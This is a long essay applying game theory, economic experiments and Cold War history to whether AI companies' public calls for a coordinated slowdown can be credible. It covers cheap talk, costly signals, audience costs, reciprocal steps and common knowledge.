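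The announcement would become self-signalling if a lab that meant to race preferred its rival to race too. In the two-lab table, the payoff for racing against a lab that slows would have to fall from 3 to below 2. This might happen if a lab that raced alone drew all the blame and regulatory scrutiny, while labs that raced together shared them.

Retaliation could have the same effect in repeated play. Suppose a lab that says nothing gets 2 in every round. If it deceives its rival, it gets 3 once, but then it is caught and gets 1 in every later round, because the rival races harder than before. A lab that means to race would then rather not be believed, as long as it gives each round more than half the weight it gives the round before.

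Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to two firms that could raise profits by producing less. A firm that says "you cut your output, and I'll cut mine" would like the other to agree even if it does not intend to cut its own. Yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin say that experiments and common sense generally support the law. If Aumann's objection held fully in practice, there would be much less reason to stop competitors from talking.

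### How fear spreads, and how talk can stop it

Real rivals don't know each other's payoffs, and that uncertainty can start an arms race that almost nobody wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two states that decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each state knows the financial, political and moral burden it would bear by building, but not the burden the other would bear. This private burden is the state's "type". A few types have such a light burden that they build whatever the other side does. The rest would prefer that neither side build, but each would build if it were sure the other would.

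This example uses invented numbers to show how fear spreads. Suppose an unarmed state facing an armed one loses 100, and a state that arms alone gains 4 before subtracting the cost of arming. Each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. A state whose cost is below 4 always arms, and any given state has a 5 percent chance of having a cost that low.

1. A state with a cost of 7 would hold back if it were certain that the other would. But there is a 5 percent chance that the other will build. Building spares the state an average loss of 5 and brings an average gain of 3.8, for a total of 8.8, which is more than 7. Every state with a cost below 8.8 therefore builds, which is 11 percent of them.
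2. Each state can work this out, so each now puts the chance of facing an armed rival at 11 percent or more. That is enough to make every state with a cost below about 14.6 build, or 18 percent.
3. The same reasoning raises the share to 27 percent, then 37, 50, 65 and 82, and finally to every state.

An arms race is then certain, even though 95 percent of states would have held back if they had been sure the other side would too. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear spreads this far when enough states have low costs of arming. In the example, the share of states with costs below any given level must be at least that level divided by 100. If low-cost states are rarer than that, the fear can stop spreading before it reaches every state.

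Now let both states announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before they decide. The obvious hope is that aggressive states will say Hawk and peaceful ones will say Dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this doesn't work, and that an arms race would still be certain. A state that admitted to being aggressive would frighten its rival into arming, so aggressive states would rather say Dove as well. The equilibrium that does work has three groups:

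- "Very tough" states, with the lowest costs, say Dove and then build. They want above all to face an unarmed rival.
- "Fairly tough" states say Hawk. They care most about matching what the other side does, and saying Hawk removes their doubt about what that will be.
- "Normal" states, which have the highest costs, say Dove and hold back if the other side says Dove too.

If both states say Hawk, neither builds, because each has shown that it isn't very tough. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal states hold back and very tough ones build. A normal state therefore takes a risk by holding back when both have said Dove. But the fairly tough states say Hawk, so too few tough states say Dove to frighten normal states into building.

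With the invented numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that 64 percent of states are normal, 17 percent fairly tough and 19 percent very tough. Cheap talk then raises the chance that neither side builds from zero to about 44 percent. If the gain from arming alone falls so far that only one state in 200 would always build, that chance rises to 73 percent, and at one in 2,000 it is 90 percent. Cheap talk can therefore make a race very unlikely, but in this example only when states that would always build are extremely rare.

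The result also depends on several other assumptions. It assumes two players, each acting as a single decision-maker, who choose only once. Their types are independent, and each side knows everything about the game except the other's type. The temptation to arm alone has to be small, because talk would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which both sides ignore what is said and the arms race goes ahead.

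The messages help only because some states say Hawk. If every type said Dove, the word would carry no information. Four AI company heads backed a slowdown in September 2026, and in a model like this one, their unanimity makes each endorsement less informative.

Baliga and Sjöström match the types in their model to historical episodes. Britain proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany in 1912, meaning to hold back if Germany did, and Germany responded like a Hawk. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, with no intention of respecting the limit. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere Doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. These examples illustrate the types but don't test the model, because historians judge each side's sincerity partly by what it did later.

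### What happens when people play these games

Economists have tested Aumann's objection in experiments with small sums of money. Each of the following experiments used a stag hunt, a game in which both players choose between a risky option that pays the most if both choose it and a safer one.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared messages from one player with messages from both. The safe choice always paid 800 points, while the risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did. Aumann's objection did not apply because a player who planned to play safe had no reason to mislead the other.

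Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated that game in Manchester and added one to which the objection did apply. In the new game, the safe choice earned a player 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not. The 160 participants played ten rounds at computers, with a new partner each time. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time.

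In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested payoffs that rewarded lying. The 252 participants in Barcelona, mostly students, played ten rounds. One player in each pair sent the other a message by completing a slip that began "I intend to play". In some sessions, the sender had to choose an action before writing the message.

| Experiment | Who sends a message | Would a liar gain? | Both take the risk, no messages | Both take the risk, with messages |
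|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player, before choosing | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | One player, after choosing | Yes | 13% | 38% |

(The figures for Cooper and colleagues come from Charness and cover the last 11 of their 22 rounds.)

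Clark and colleagues found strong support for Aumann's argument. When both players announced the risky choice, both then made it 93 percent of the time in the game where a liar had nothing to gain, but only 25 percent of the time in the game where a liar gained. Messages made people more willing to take the risk in the second game, but often only one player took it, and the share of rounds in which the two made different choices rose from 27 to 47 percent. For two labs, that would mean more cases in which one slows and the other overtakes it.

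Charness found the opposite when senders wrote first and chose afterwards. They announced the risky choice 95 percent of the time and made it 94 percent of the time. When he used the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona, with messages from one player, both players took the risk in 84 percent of pairs, so the payoffs alone do not explain the disagreement. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust handwriting more than a computer message, and that students in the two cities may have expected different things of one another, but nobody has settled which of these matters most.

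Charness's results when senders chose before announcing their choice fit Farrell's reply to Aumann. In this order, 82 percent of senders still announced the risky choice, but only 57 percent of those announcements were true. Of the six groups of six players, two took the risk almost every time, two soon gave up on it, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. On Charness's most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from play without messages.

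Players may not send a message even when it would be credible. Clark and colleagues ran a third game, in which a player who meant to play safe preferred the other to play safe too. Announcing the risky choice was therefore self-signalling, meaning that players had reason to do it only if they intended to follow through. Of the 25 pairs in which both players announced it, 18 followed through. But only about half of all announcements were for the risky choice, and most pairs settled on the safe one. Playing safe earned 900, compared with 1,000 for the best outcome, so players had little reason to risk getting nothing.

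Written messages had almost no effect on cooperation among Charness's players in the prisoner's dilemma. They promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and broke the promise about nine times in ten. But in Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of 45 results from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, which is a large effect. The increase was about 1.2 standard deviations for face-to-face talk and less than 0.5 for written messages. It was also larger in bigger groups.

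Farrell and Rabin offer a reason why talk can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. Judging by experiments with moderate stakes, many people enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates back, which turns the game into something like a stag hunt. A company's managers may feel the same way, but they also answer to investors, and the stakes are far higher than the roughly ten dollars Charness's participants earned.

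The experiments differ from an AI race in other important ways. Players knew every payoff, chose between two clearly defined actions, and generally saw the result after each round. AI labs disagree about the payoffs and can't easily see whether a rival has slowed. They are also more likely to have made large investments before they speak, and Charness found messages least reliable when players chose their action before sending them. But labs meet repeatedly and have reputations to lose, while the experimenters kept players anonymous to remove those influences. The experiments are good evidence that free messages can move people out of a bad equilibrium, but they give no reliable estimate of how often messages would move firms or states.

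### The Tsar's appeal of 1898

In 1898, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia publicly called for a halt to the growth of armaments. On August 24, his foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muravyov, handed foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a note that described this growth as a crushing burden and invited governments to a conference on how to stop it.

Russia had a financial reason to ask. Austria-Hungary was preparing to buy quick-firing field guns, and Russia, which was already paying for new rifles, would have struggled to match them. The war minister, Alexei Kuropatkin, had suggested that the two countries agree not to buy the guns. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, who wanted the money for economic development, preferred an appeal to all the powers.

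Peace campaigners were delighted, but governments were suspicious. Russia had leased Port Arthur in China five months earlier and was enlarging its Pacific fleet. France, Russia's ally, had received no warning and feared that a freeze would make the loss of Alsace and Lorraine to Germany permanent. The appeal had the weakness Aumann later described, because Russia would have gained from other countries' restraint whether or not it meant to restrain itself.

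Russia's shortage of money made the appeal more believable in one respect, because a government that can't afford new guns really does want to avoid buying them. But it also made agreement less attractive to Germany, which had less to gain by promising to wait if Russia was going to fall behind anyway. A call can convince listeners that the caller is sincere and still give them a reason to refuse.

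Twenty-six states met at The Hague from May to July 1899. Russia proposed that they freeze their armies and military budgets for five years and their naval budgets for three. The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that the German people were not collapsing under the cost of their army. He also objected that a limit on troop numbers would leave out other sources of strength, such as railways. The military experts concluded that states could hardly fix troop numbers without also regulating the rest of their defences, which every country organised differently. The conference declared that limits on military spending were extremely desirable, but it did not adopt any.

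The conference achieved more on subjects where states' interests were closer. After the cool response to his first note, Muravyov had sent a second in January 1899 that added arbitration and the laws of war to the agenda. The delegates created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was in practice a list of arbitrators with a supporting office that states could choose to use. They agreed on rules for war on land and extended the protection of the wounded to war at sea. They also adopted declarations against expanding bullets, shells designed to spread poison gas and, for five years, bombs dropped from balloons.

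The appeal deserves some credit for these results, because without it there would probably have been no conference in 1899. It deserves less credit for the content of the rules on land warfare, which drew heavily on a declaration that delegates drafted in Brussels in 1874 but governments never ratified. Russia itself soon benefited from one of the procedures the conference had created, the commission of inquiry. In October 1904 its Baltic fleet fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The incident brought Britain and Russia close to war, and they used a commission of inquiry to settle the dispute.

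## Costly signals: restraint that proves something

Tsar Nicholas could have made his appeal whether or not he meant to hold back. Listeners learn more from what game theorists call a costly signal, an act that would require too great a sacrifice from an insincere caller. An act's value as a signal depends on the difference between what sincere and insincere callers would lose by it, so even a ruinous sacrifice proves nothing if both would lose the same amount.

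Suppose lab B will slow only if it believes lab A will too. A may be sincere, with the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, or a secret racer, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If A fails to convince B, both labs race and A gets 2. If A succeeds, a sincere A slows and gets 4, while a secret racer races and gets 5. Convincing B is therefore worth 2 to a sincere lab and 3 to a secret racer.

A can't prove its good faith by giving away money, because a racer gains more from being believed than a sincere lab does. Any gift large enough to deter the racer would also deter the sincere lab, and a gift of 2.5 would deter only the sincere lab. A needs an act that hurts a racer more than it hurts a sincere lab. Suppose A lends outside safety researchers the chips it would need for its next big training run. A sincere lab planned to leave most of those chips idle, so the loan lowers its payoff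 by 1. A racer needs them to exploit B's pause, so the loan lowers its payoff by 4. The sincere lab makes the loan because it ends up with 3 instead of 2, while the racer refuses because it would end up with 1 instead of 2. Restraint is often a better signal than spending because holding back does the most harm to a lab that was planning to get ahead.

### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. The loan of chips is a sunk cost. A public promise can tie a lab's hands if the lab would lose customers or the trust of regulators by breaking it.

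Tied hands can make even a racer slow down, as the two-lab numbers show. Suppose A promises to slow and would lose 1.5 by breaking its word. A sincere lab keeps the promise and loses nothing. A racer that has convinced B would now get 3.5 by racing and 4 by slowing, so it slows too. B no longer needs to know which kind of lab A is, because the promise has made slowing the better choice for both.

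But if B races after all, A gets 0 by keeping its promise and 0.5 by breaking it, so it has either stayed behind or damaged its reputation for nothing. Leaders in Fearon's model face a similar danger. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war, because a leader for whom backing down would be too damaging may have to fight.

### Do audiences punish broken commitments?

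Much of the research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the penalties that voters, staff, customers or partners impose on a speaker who goes back on a public commitment. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for them with a survey experiment. He asked American adults to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. In one version the president stayed out from the start. In another he threatened to send troops and then did not. The United States did not intervene in either version, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further, and it was clearest among politically active people, who have the most influence on governments.

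A survey of this kind can't show whether the penalty is large enough to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz did not compare the penalty with the political damage of going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down may still back down if he would lose 20 by going to war.

Historians and political scientists have also had trouble finding audience costs in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. They argued that leaders avoid threats that would leave them no way out, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, though, because leaders who expect a heavy punishment for backing down will rarely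 risk having to do so, and strong audience costs would therefore also leave little evidence.

A signal also fails if its target doesn't notice the cost. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites evidence suggesting that Nikita Khrushchev gave little thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, although President Kennedy had committed himself on television. The paper's own survey was more favourable to the theory. It asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who threatens to remove a US base by force and then does nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat. The threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely by 22 to 24 points. The results were almost the same whether the leader was a dictator or an elected politician. Ordinary people evidently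 understand the idea, but decision-makers in a crisis may rely on other evidence.

All these studies concern threats to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) provides the closest evidence on promises of restraint. About 2,200 people read a scenario like Tomz's. In some versions, the president said that the country would stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. He lost support for breaking his word, but less than a president who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. In both cases, the president lost less support if he explained that new information had changed his mind. A lab that broke a promise to slow down would probably have such an explanation, because in a close race it could usually point to a rival's recent release.

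### What a caller has to go back on

A lab that says everyone should slow down has promised nothing about what it will do if the others keep racing. If it races too, it can point out that it has broken no commitment. So a call for joint restraint creates almost no audience cost, in the strict sense, for continuing to race.

A public call for a slowdown may hurt a lab's reputation later if the lab doesn't act on it. A lab that asks for a law will look bad if its lobbyists then fight the bill, and a lab that says it would join a general slowdown will look bad if one begins and it stays out. The more exact the call was, the worse the lab will look. After a vague call, a lab can welcome the principle and oppose the details, or decide that this is not the slowdown it had in mind. A lab that wants to be believed can rule out these excuses by saying in advance what the rule should contain and which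 version it would accept against its own interest.

Third parties can also turn a statement into a costly signal. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article on cooperation between governments, considers firms that make costly changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. If competition forces the firms to adjust enough, a leader who really wants to cooperate can reveal this simply by saying so. A call to slow AI would work in a similar way if investors took it seriously and put less money into the caller's next data centre, because a lab that secretly meant to race would lose funding by making the call. The call would not be a costly signal if investors funded the lab as before.

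The public may hear a call for a coordinated slowdown as a promise that the caller never made. Psychologists have found this kind of reaction in research on hypocrisy.

### How listeners treat callers who don't act

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of an act falsely signals that they don't commit it. In the first study, 619 people read about characters such as an athlete on a team where someone had used banned drugs. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they knew nothing about that character's own behaviour. In another study, condemning a wrong did more for a character's reputation than saying "I don't do that". Readers also thought worse of someone who condemned illegal downloading while doing it than of someone who did it and lied about it.

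If the false signal is the problem, an admission should remove it. The fourth study tested this with "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, readers judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to a different but equally serious wrong didn't help. A lab that says "we are racing too, and we think the race is dangerous" should therefore lose less respect than one that lets people assume it is holding back.

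*On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, a later set of six studies with 3,545 participants, suggests a limit. It found that a speaker who says lying is sometimes acceptable, and acts accordingly, can face a greater social penalty than a hypocrite who condemns all lying. These speakers lowered the standard, whereas the honest hypocrites in the 2017 study kept it and admitted falling short. Labs usually do something closer to lowering the standard when they say that racing is bad in general but justified for them as things stand. That position may be reasonable and still sound worse than admitting they fall short.

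A caller's reputation matters mainly because it affects whether anyone does what the caller asks. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues studied a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns with 1.4 million residents. Volunteer organisers in each town encouraged their neighbours to sign up. Organisers who had panels installed on their own homes through the programme recruited 62.8 percent more households than those who hadn't. Keener organisers might have been more likely both to install and to recruit, but the effect remained when the researchers accounted for this using the suitability of each organiser's roof, which has nothing to do with enthusiasm.

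An experiment in the same project separated what an organiser did from what he believed. Participants read that someone had overheard him talking about solar power in private, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had installed panels but privately thought them useless. Kraft-Todd and colleagues conclude that an example persuades mostly because it shows what the advocate believes. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown but can't risk stopping alone might therefore persuade people with other evidence of belief, though outsiders seldom hear what chief executives say in private.

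Advocates who don't act themselves seem to lose less support when they call for a common rule than when they urge neighbours to install solar panels. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), 3,646 Americans read about a climate researcher who gives a talk, advises people to use less energy and recommends one public policy. Someone in the audience then asks about the researcher's own energy use at home. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.51 if he used little energy and 0.07 if he used a lot. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for most of the six policies tested. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

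The researcher's credibility fell by about 22 percent of its scale, while support for his policy fell by about 5 percent of its scale. People could think him a hypocrite and still think a carbon tax was a good idea. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two earlier surveys by the same team, which covered about 3,000 Americans and found a similar loss of credibility. The damage was also reversible. In a further study with 1,772 participants, a researcher who had cut down from constant flying to two trips a year was about as credible as one who had always had a small footprint. Participants in these studies were judging invented people they had read about minutes earlier, and those in the policy survey were more liberal than the country as a whole.

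Bare statements of support can help too. In *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision*, Kessler (2017) gave employees in workplace charity campaigns an easy way to announce that they supported a cause, without binding them to give anything. Donations rose by $865 per campaign, or 16 percent of average giving. So a caller can achieve something without acting first. But competing labs fear that others will exploit their restraint, a fear that colleagues giving to charity don't share.

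### Steps small enough to survive betrayal

Partial restraint falls between merely calling for a slowdown and stopping completely. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States reduce Cold War tension through a series of small unilateral steps. It would announce each step in advance as part of a general policy, carry it out on schedule and invite the Soviet Union to respond in kind. It would keep taking steps for a while even without a response. No step would weaken its ability to retaliate, and if the Soviet Union took advantage of one, the United States would respond in proportion and then try again. Osgood called the method "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

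Osgood's steps had to be safe, but a step that is too safe proves nothing, because an enemy could take it too and wait for a better moment to strike. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used game theory to find when a step is both safe enough to take and costly enough to be believed. He concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will run greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will.

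*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates the model with simple payoffs for two players who meet twice, where the second meeting matters more. In that meeting, a trustworthy player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperator. For an untrustworthy player, these payoffs are reversed. Any player loses 1 if the other exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The first meeting has the same payoffs, multiplied by a number that sets the stakes.

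Suppose each player thinks there is one chance in three that the other is trustworthy, and the first meeting is 80 percent as important as the second. An untrustworthy player gets 0.53 on average by exploiting the other immediately. It gets only 0.4 by cooperating first and exploiting the other in the second meeting, because it risks being exploited itself and gives up the chance to exploit the other in the first. So it exploits immediately. A trustworthy player gets 0.67 on average by cooperating in the first meeting and 0.27 by refusing, so it cooperates. After the first meeting, each player therefore knows whether the other is trustworthy. If the first meeting were only half as important as the second, an untrustworthy player would do better to cooperate and wait. If the first meeting were three times as important as the second, even a trustworthy player would refuse to cooperate for fear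 of being exploited.

The range of first steps that work, as a share of the stakes in the second meeting, depends on how much the players trust each other to begin with:

| Chance that the other is trustworthy | Smallest step that is informative | Largest step worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |

With these payoffs, some step always works, however suspicious the players are. But when trust is low, the range of steps that work is so narrow that a player could easily miss it, because no real government or company can measure the stakes to within a few percent.

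The payoffs for the two labs make reassurance harder still. A secret racer that fools its rival in the second meeting gains 3 over a joint race, while a sincere lab that cooperates gains only 2. By the same calculation, no first step works unless each lab puts the chance that the other is sincere above 2/7, or about 29 percent. If each puts it at one in three, the step has to be between 60 and 67 percent of the main stakes. Kydd's condition fails when trust is very low because the racer will run larger risks than the sincere lab to reach the second meeting with its rival off guard. In AI, a lab could quite possibly gain more from deception than from honest restraint, if a few months' lead is worth as much as some people think.

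Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for stakes of up to a dollar in the second meeting. They assigned each player a type at random and told each how likely the other was to be trustworthy. The results matched Kydd's predictions. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second meeting most often when the first was of middling importance. Fewer than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first meeting were trustworthy when it was trivial, compared with nearly 85 percent when it was twice as important as the second.

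But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When the initial chance that the other player was trustworthy was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second meeting, even after a first step of about the right size. Partial restraint seems to build trust, but unreliably, and it works best between rivals who already have some trust.

Anthropic's partial step of accepting embedded evaluators reveals more about its intentions than its six-week delay. A lab secretly set on winning might accept a delay that its engineers needed anyway, but it would be less willing to let outsiders watch its training runs.

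### Halting nuclear tests

Governments tried several of these signals during the Cold War. By the late 1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests was frightening people in many countries. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced it was halting its tests and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It said it would feel free to resume if they kept testing.

The timing made this a weak signal. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific. Even a government that planned to keep testing indefinitely would have wanted a few months to study its results, especially if the pause embarrassed its rival. President Eisenhower called the announcement a gimmick. The American tests went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed its own at the end of September.

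The announcement still increased the pressure on Washington, where the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was already worried that testing was hurting the country's reputation abroad. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring posts could police a ban. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when negotiations would open, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three powers hurried to fit in more tests before the deadline. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and then testing stopped. The fear of fallout and the scientists' report might have led to the same result without the Soviet halt, though perhaps not as soon.

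The joint moratorium lasted almost three years with no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it did. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, so it must have been preparing while the negotiations continued. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric ones.

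The United States could survive this betrayal because it had by far the larger arsenal. But the betrayal damaged trust, and in March 1962 Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

Yet Kennedy came close to doing so on June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. There was good reason to think the country could withstand a betrayal this time, because other countries can detect atmospheric explosions from outside, so a Soviet test would not stay secret, and American scientists could go on testing underground. For the same reasons, the pledge required little sacrifice. The United States had finished its last atmospheric series the previous November, and a president who planned another for 1964 could have said much the same thing. The pledge limited what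 Kennedy could do later more than it made him give up anything at the time, because to resume atmospheric testing first he would have had to break his word in front of the whole world.

The Soviet Union responded quickly. Its newspapers printed the speech in full, and on July 2 Khrushchev proposed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text in ten days, and ministers signed it on August 5, eight weeks after the speech. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described that summer as an experiment in the kind of reciprocal steps Osgood had recommended.

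Events before Kennedy's speech may also help explain the treaty. The missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and they had already agreed to hold the Moscow talks when he spoke. The treaty also left out underground tests, which had stalled earlier negotiations because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Leaving them out made agreement possible but limited what the treaty achieved. Both countries went on to carry out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty.

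Two decades later, the Soviet Union tried a signal that required a much greater sacrifice. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the old objection that nobody could verify a ban. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

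The Soviet halt of nearly 19 months was better evidence of sincerity than the pause of 1958 or Kennedy's pledge. The United States still did not join, because President Reagan's administration had reasons to test that did not depend on Soviet intentions. The administration wanted to develop new weapons, and it argued that a country relying on nuclear deterrence had to keep checking that its bombs worked. In the two-lab game, this corresponds to a player that prefers to continue even if the other side stops, so no proof of good faith can persuade it to stop.

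The Soviet halt did have some influence in Congress, where many members disagreed with the president about testing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year ban on all but the smallest American tests, though it gave way to Reagan that autumn before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Gorbachev announced another halt, this one for a year, in October 1991, when the Cold War was over and the case for new warheads was much weaker. The following year Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American testing over the objections of President George H. W. Bush.

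## Common knowledge: what saying it in public adds

A costly signal can convince one lab that its rival is sincere. But two labs can each be sure the other is sincere and still race, because each also has to predict what the other will do, and that depends on what the second lab believes about the first.

Suppose labs A and B both have the stag hunt payoffs, so each will slow if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that the other will. At first, each thinks the other is equally likely to be willing to slow or to be a secret racer. They could then be in any of three states:

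1. *Both are willing, but neither knows this about the other.* Each sees at best an even chance that the other will slow. That is too low, so both race, although both would rather have slowed together.

2. *Each knows that the other is willing.* Say A hears this about B from a former employee, and B hears the same about A, but neither finds out what the other has heard. A assumes that B still sees only an even chance and will race, so A races too. B does the same for the same reason. More gossip just moves the doubt up a level. If A learns that B knows about A's willingness, it can still worry that B thinks A is in the dark about B.

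3. *Their willingness is common knowledge.* Both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This could happen if both labs declared on the same stage that they would slow together, and each believed the other. If each then sees a 90 percent chance that the other will slow, slowing is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9.

The labs want the same thing in all three states, and the public declaration changes only what they expect. It makes a joint slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two labs that still expect a race will do best by racing.

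### When confirmations are not enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that trying to build up these levels one private message at a time can fail, even when the exchange is very long. In the paper's game, only one of two players learns which of two situations they are in.

In a version for the two labs, racing is usually best for each lab whatever the other does. Occasionally there is a danger that gives both labs the stag hunt payoffs, and only A can detect it. When A detects the danger, its computer automatically emails B's, B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1 percent chance of going missing.

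1. If B receives nothing, it concludes that there is probably no danger, and races.
2. Suppose A has sent its first message and had no reply. Either that message went missing, which had a 1 percent chance, or B's reply did, which had a 0.99 percent chance. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, and in that case B knows nothing and races. A therefore sees at most a 49.75 percent chance that B will slow. That is below 2/3, so A races.
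3. Suppose B has received the first message, replied and heard nothing more. Its reply probably went missing, by the same slight margin, which would leave A in the position just described. So B races.

The same argument applies at every step, so both labs race even after a hundred confirmations. By then each knows about the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels.

The result depends on how confident a lab has to be that the other will slow before it will slow itself. If a 40 percent chance were enough, A could slow as soon as it detected the danger, and B could slow on receiving a single message. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, found a similar pattern in nine stag hunt experiments. People hunted the stag more often when they needed less than an even chance that their partner would join them, though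 there were exceptions in both cases. The labs need a 2/3 chance, which puts them in the range where people hunted the stag less often.

According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, coordination can also fail among several players who meet publicly but never all together. A series of two-sided talks between AI companies, or between governments, could leave the same kind of doubt.

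### Why public events work

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts are ways to produce common knowledge. He imagines two colleagues separated on a crowded bus home. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. One of them sees the other look up at the shout, but can't tell whether the other has seen him. So he stays on the bus, even though he knows they both heard the invitation. If they had been standing face to face, a glance would have shown each that the other knew they had both heard, and they could have got off together.

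A public event works like that glance, because people in the audience can see one another receiving the message. Chwe uses this to explain why some ancient meeting places and modern city halls seat people in inward-facing circles. He also applies it to advertising for products, such as a new type of computer, that people want more if they expect others to buy them too. Most advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, are for such products. The companies that sell them also tend to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes, where each viewer knows that many others are watching.

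If the head of an AI company privately assured every rival that the company would join a slowdown, each rival would learn that company's position but nothing about the other rivals. A public statement reaches all of them at once, along with their staff and regulators, and none of them can later claim not to have heard it.

### People settle for less than full common knowledge

Nobody can think through an endless chain of beliefs, yet people coordinate all the time. Chwe argues that they learn from experience which situations produce common knowledge, much as drivers stop at a red light without working out what other drivers expect them to do.

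De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested something close to this. In one of their two studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who both saw a student spill coffee. Participants then read a sentence about what each guard knew the other knew, with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow. 89.5 percent thought such a belief was justified when the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, compared with 17.5 percent when bookshelves had hidden the guards from each other. Most people seem to infer common knowledge from a public event without working through the layers, but some also infer it when there is none.

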